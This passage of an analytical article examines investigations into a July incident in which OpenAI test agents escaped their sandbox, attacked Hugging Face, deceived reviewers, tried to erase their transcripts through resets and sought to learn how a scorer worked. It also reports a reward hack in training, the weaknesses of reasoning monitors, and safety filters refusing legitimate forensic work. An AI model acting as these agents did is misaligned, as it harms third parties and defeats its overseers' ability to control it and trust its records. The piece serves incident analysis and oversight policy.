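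The reconstruction still has limits. Hugging Face writes of "the agent", but METR and Redwood Research later found that about 700 agents took part. The launchpad combined the agents' activity, and the message board that could have distinguished them was inside OpenAI. The published times also differ. In noze's summary, commands ran with full administrator rights on the launchpad from 04:01 on 9 July, but OpenAI dates the first confirmed access of this kind to 11:34. The companies may have confirmed access by different standards, or one may have lacked the earlier records.

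### Why hosted models refused the analysis

Hugging Face used AI agents to read the attack logs because people could not have examined so many actions quickly. It first tried leading models through their developers' paid services. Hugging Face says the developers' safety filters blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code, because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

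Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Because the company ran the model on its own machines, the stolen credentials in the logs did not reach another company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

METR and Redwood's investigators ran into the same kind of filter when they used GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI gave them access without it. A provider can make an exception for investigators it knows, but a company under attack may not have time to arrange one. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns responders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. Hugging Face recommends having a vetted model that can run in-house ready before an incident. The vetting could usefully include giving the model logs from an old attack to see whether it refuses.

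### Records that seemed to be missing

Investigators sometimes conclude too early that a record does not exist. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked vehicle in Key Largo, Florida. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. In the lawsuit that followed, *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla said it did not have a key set of data from the crash.

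The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a hacker working for the plaintiffs had recovered the data from a chip in the car. The car had also sent a copy to Tesla shortly after the crash. Tesla later acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along but denied hiding it deliberately. Earlier that month, a federal jury had found Tesla partly responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

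When an organisation says it has no record, the system may never have made one, someone may have deleted it, or nobody may have found it. Investigators can only tell which by searching, so they should preserve the original device and look for evidence that it sent copies elsewhere. Deleting a file often removes only the computer's reference to it, and the contents survive until something overwrites them. An organisation that keeps an index of what each device uploads could find the answer in minutes instead of years.

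Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that it could not determine how attackers first got in for 34% of the intrusions it investigated in 2024. It saw the size of that share as a possible sign of weak logging and detection. The figure covers only cases where an organisation called in Mandiant, so the share among all intrusions could be higher or lower. It also does not show how many of the unexplained cases involved missing logs.

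An organisation that never finds out how an attacker got in can still learn from what the attacker did next. It could detect the next intrusion sooner by adding an alert for the earliest stage of the attack it can see. But it cannot know whether it has closed the original route, so it has less reason to believe it has reduced the chance of a repeat.

### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

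Hugging Face's records could show what the agents did but not why. OpenAI had transcripts containing the agents' reasoning, and it let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examine them at its offices. It first offered two days, then invited the researchers back twice, for six days in total.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which came from a search for signs of the intrusion. This sample is poor evidence of how common the attack was because it leaves out agents that saw the message board but did not attack anyone. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the main board. The two sets overlapped and totaled about 1,300 transcripts. METR also received 1.2 million entries from the board. Agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of entries each, and the investigators pieced these together into more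 than 70,000 messages and files.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

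The gaps in the data and the unreliable readers weakened some conclusions more than others.

| Limitation | Conclusion it weakens |
|---|---|
| The transcripts gave no times for individual actions | The order of events that happened close together |
| Container resets erased some activity | No agent had erased its own history by 13 July |
| OpenAI selected most transcripts because they mentioned the main board | About 700 agents joined the attack |
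| The AI readers tended to accept the agents' point of view | The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people |

The resets are especially hard to investigate because they removed recent activity from the transcript. Each reset returned an agent and its container, the isolated environment in which it works, to an earlier state. Some agents tried to trigger resets to erase their recent activity. If one had succeeded, its transcript might have looked like one from an accidental reset. METR considers success unlikely because the message board recorded many failed attempts, but it could not rule it out.

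The readers' sympathy with the agents matters most when judging intent. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face and described the change as harmless. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the plan. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in the Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

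Estimates that depended on the readers' judgement also varied with the criteria. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts under a strict definition, and about 50% did under looser ones. The message count is more reliable because it comes from a direct copy of the board.

### The dispute over scope and access

Critics have focused on the terms of the investigation, which OpenAI dictated, according to The Indian Express. METR gives the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The investigators could not run the main model and had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report.

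The agreed limits on the questions may have restricted learning more than the dates did. The investigators could examine what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. They had agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. Answers to those questions would have helped OpenAI and others decide which controls to change.

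METR replies that OpenAI answered its questions openly, supplied more data when asked and set a good precedent. It says that the report notes any removals by OpenAI that were important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

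That reply is fairly persuasive about the facts in the report, because the investigators disclosed their own weaknesses in unusual detail and OpenAI's later data made their findings more complete. It is less persuasive about independence, because a company that can refuse the next visit has influence even if it never requests a change. The arrangement produced a better account than OpenAI could credibly have given alone, but outsiders left the company's own decisions largely unexamined.

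### Causes and coincidences in the July attack

Investigators of the same attack disagreed about the agents' motive. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the solutions to ExploitGym, and OpenAI's technical report gives a similar explanation. METR concluded they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The newsletter Platformer said METR's finding corrected an error the newsletter had been making since the attack.

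To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof that it broke into the target program. In METR's account, agents had worked out within four hours how the test generated its flags, so they could already produce the flag for any task without breaking in. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Details of the scorer might have helped them get around that check, but stolen answers would not have.

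METR's explanation fits these facts better. Hugging Face's records could not have shown which explanation was right, because an agent looking for solutions and an agent looking for clues about the scorer might open the same five datasets. The difference was in the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI had. The explanations also suggest different fixes. If the agents wanted solutions, OpenAI could make the solutions harder to find, but this would do little to stop agents that already had the answers and were worried about the scorer.

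In OpenAI's version of the test, no model checked the agents' methods, so they could apparently have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

Impossible tasks are another likely cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

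The association is strong, but it does not show that impossibility alone led the agents to use the board. Agents also became more likely to use the board the longer they worked, and those with impossible tasks had no legitimate way to finish early. OpenAI could separate the effects of impossibility and working time by giving agents solvable and impossible tasks with the same time limit, then comparing how often they left the sandbox. Outsiders cannot run that experiment on the main model because OpenAI has restricted access to it.

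In one experiment, OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software from its public coding product, and their tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. They suggest that the test's minimal instructions contributed to the behaviour, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the instructions because it changed the software too.

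### Replaying the attack against a new monitor

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, and the timeline makes this plausible. The agents first reached the internet on 8 July and first took secret data from a Hugging Face server about 76 hours later. A monitor could have missed the first two days of activity and still given a day's warning. The agents also discussed their plans openly in their reasoning.

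OpenAI's technical report does not explain how the company tested the claim. A convincing replay would feed the monitor the recorded runs in their original order, with only the data available at each point. It would need complete transcripts, including the reasoning, because a missing stretch might contain the first warning. It would also need accurate times, which the transcripts METR received did not have. OpenAI may have dated the relevant warnings individually, as it did for 20 actions at METR's request, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

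The replay should also include harmless runs, because a monitor can catch a known attack simply by flagging almost everything. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests. If the monitor would have flagged most of them, the warning about the message board might have been one of thousands. OpenAI has not published the number of false alerts.

A page only warns staff, and they let the test continue after the alert on 27 June. The monitor would have prevented the attack only if staff had followed OpenAI's new pause rule. Replaying old transcripts cannot test whether tired staff would follow that rule at night.

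Catching one known incident is very weak evidence that a monitor will catch the next. By the auditor's calculation, a monitor that catches one incident out of one could still miss up to 95% of similar incidents, at 95% confidence. The 1,200 agents that used the board were copying one another, so they do not count as 1,200 separate tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of AI agents misbehaving. If a monitor caught all 44, and they were independent examples of the incidents it will face, the upper limit on its miss rate would fall to about 7%.

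Developers should also set aside some incidents for testing the monitor and not use them in its design. If OpenAI used the July transcripts to improve its monitor, replaying them would be a poor test of whether it can catch new problems. A fairer test would use runs that the monitor's designers had not examined, such as those behind an incident discovered later.

A control can pass this kind of test and still fail. The rebuilt Artifactory server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, so the repair appeared to work, but agents regained internet access less than two days later.

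Monitors that read reasoning also depend on models writing it down, and future models may learn that developers read it and write less. One agent wondered in its transcript whether its thoughts were logged, and many were careful about their actions but open about their plans. Testing a monitor on old transcripts therefore can't measure how well it would work on models that write down less of their reasoning.

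### What different investigators can learn

No single investigator had all the records of the July attack. The table sets out what people in different positions can usually examine.

| Investigator | Available records | What they can establish | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Transcripts, training runs, model files, internal logs | How training encouraged the behaviour and whether a change reduces it | What happened on other organisations' systems |
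| Invited researchers | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Whether the developer's account fits that evidence | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| A company using a rented model | Its own prompts, outputs, tool calls and permissions | Which input and which permission led to the harm | Why the model complied |
| The victim of an attack | Its own logs and anything the intruder left behind | How the intruder got in and what it touched | Who was responsible and why |
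| The public | Published reports | Whether they have the same weakness | Whether the reports are complete |

Only OpenAI's staff could trace the behaviour back to training, because neither Hugging Face nor a customer could have discovered the link from its own logs, however complete. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it copy the original into its answer, and the training system rewarded the agent. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during the training runs behind the July model.

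The shop, by contrast, cannot retrain its rented model, but it can remove the altered guide and limit the key without understanding why the model followed the guide's instructions. It can then send the provider the model version, the passage and the output, so the provider can look for the same failure elsewhere.

METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine training data, which would bring them closer to the first row of the table. OpenAI took a step in that direction on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring systems. It will assess whether training encouraged models to work against their developers,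 which is one of the subjects METR had to leave out in August.

The agreements still leave OpenAI much of the control. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and choose which staff Apollo may interview. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Zvi welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

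These assessors are not investigating a particular incident, but terms like theirs would suit an investigation better than the ones METR had in July and August. Investigators with months to work could read more transcripts themselves, and if they had the right to describe what they could not see, readers could judge the gaps.

### What to tell other organisations

Most organisations will learn about an incident from somebody else's report, so the report should contain what they need to check their own systems. It should name the affected product and version, the accounts and addresses the intruder used, and the times of the main events in a stated time zone. If an AI agent was involved, the report should also give the model's version, instructions and tools, and say which safeguards were switched off.

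Disclosing a flaw before it is fixed can help other attackers. Hugging Face's July reports mentioned only an unnamed program for fetching software packages, and OpenAI did not publicly name Artifactory until 28 July, according to Forlini. The delay was defensible if it gave JFrog, which makes Artifactory, time to fix the flaw. Organisations can limit this risk by telling the vendor at once and publishing the details when customers can install a patch.

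The incident report should state which records investigators examined, the period those records covered and what was missing. It should include earlier alerts and what staff decided about them, because another company may have a similar alert that it has not yet reviewed. For each fix, it should say how the organisation tested it and how many false alerts the test produced.

First reports are often wrong in places, and waiting for certainty can leave other victims exposed. Dubach argues that Hugging Face was right to say on 16 July that it was still assessing the effect on customers, and then to give firmer findings on 27 July. It handled a smaller correction less well. On 29 July, Forlini noticed that the company had quietly edited its timeline to clarify that the agents had broken into a customer's application on Modal, not into Modal itself. A dated note would have told earlier readers,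 including Modal's other customers, that the account had changed.
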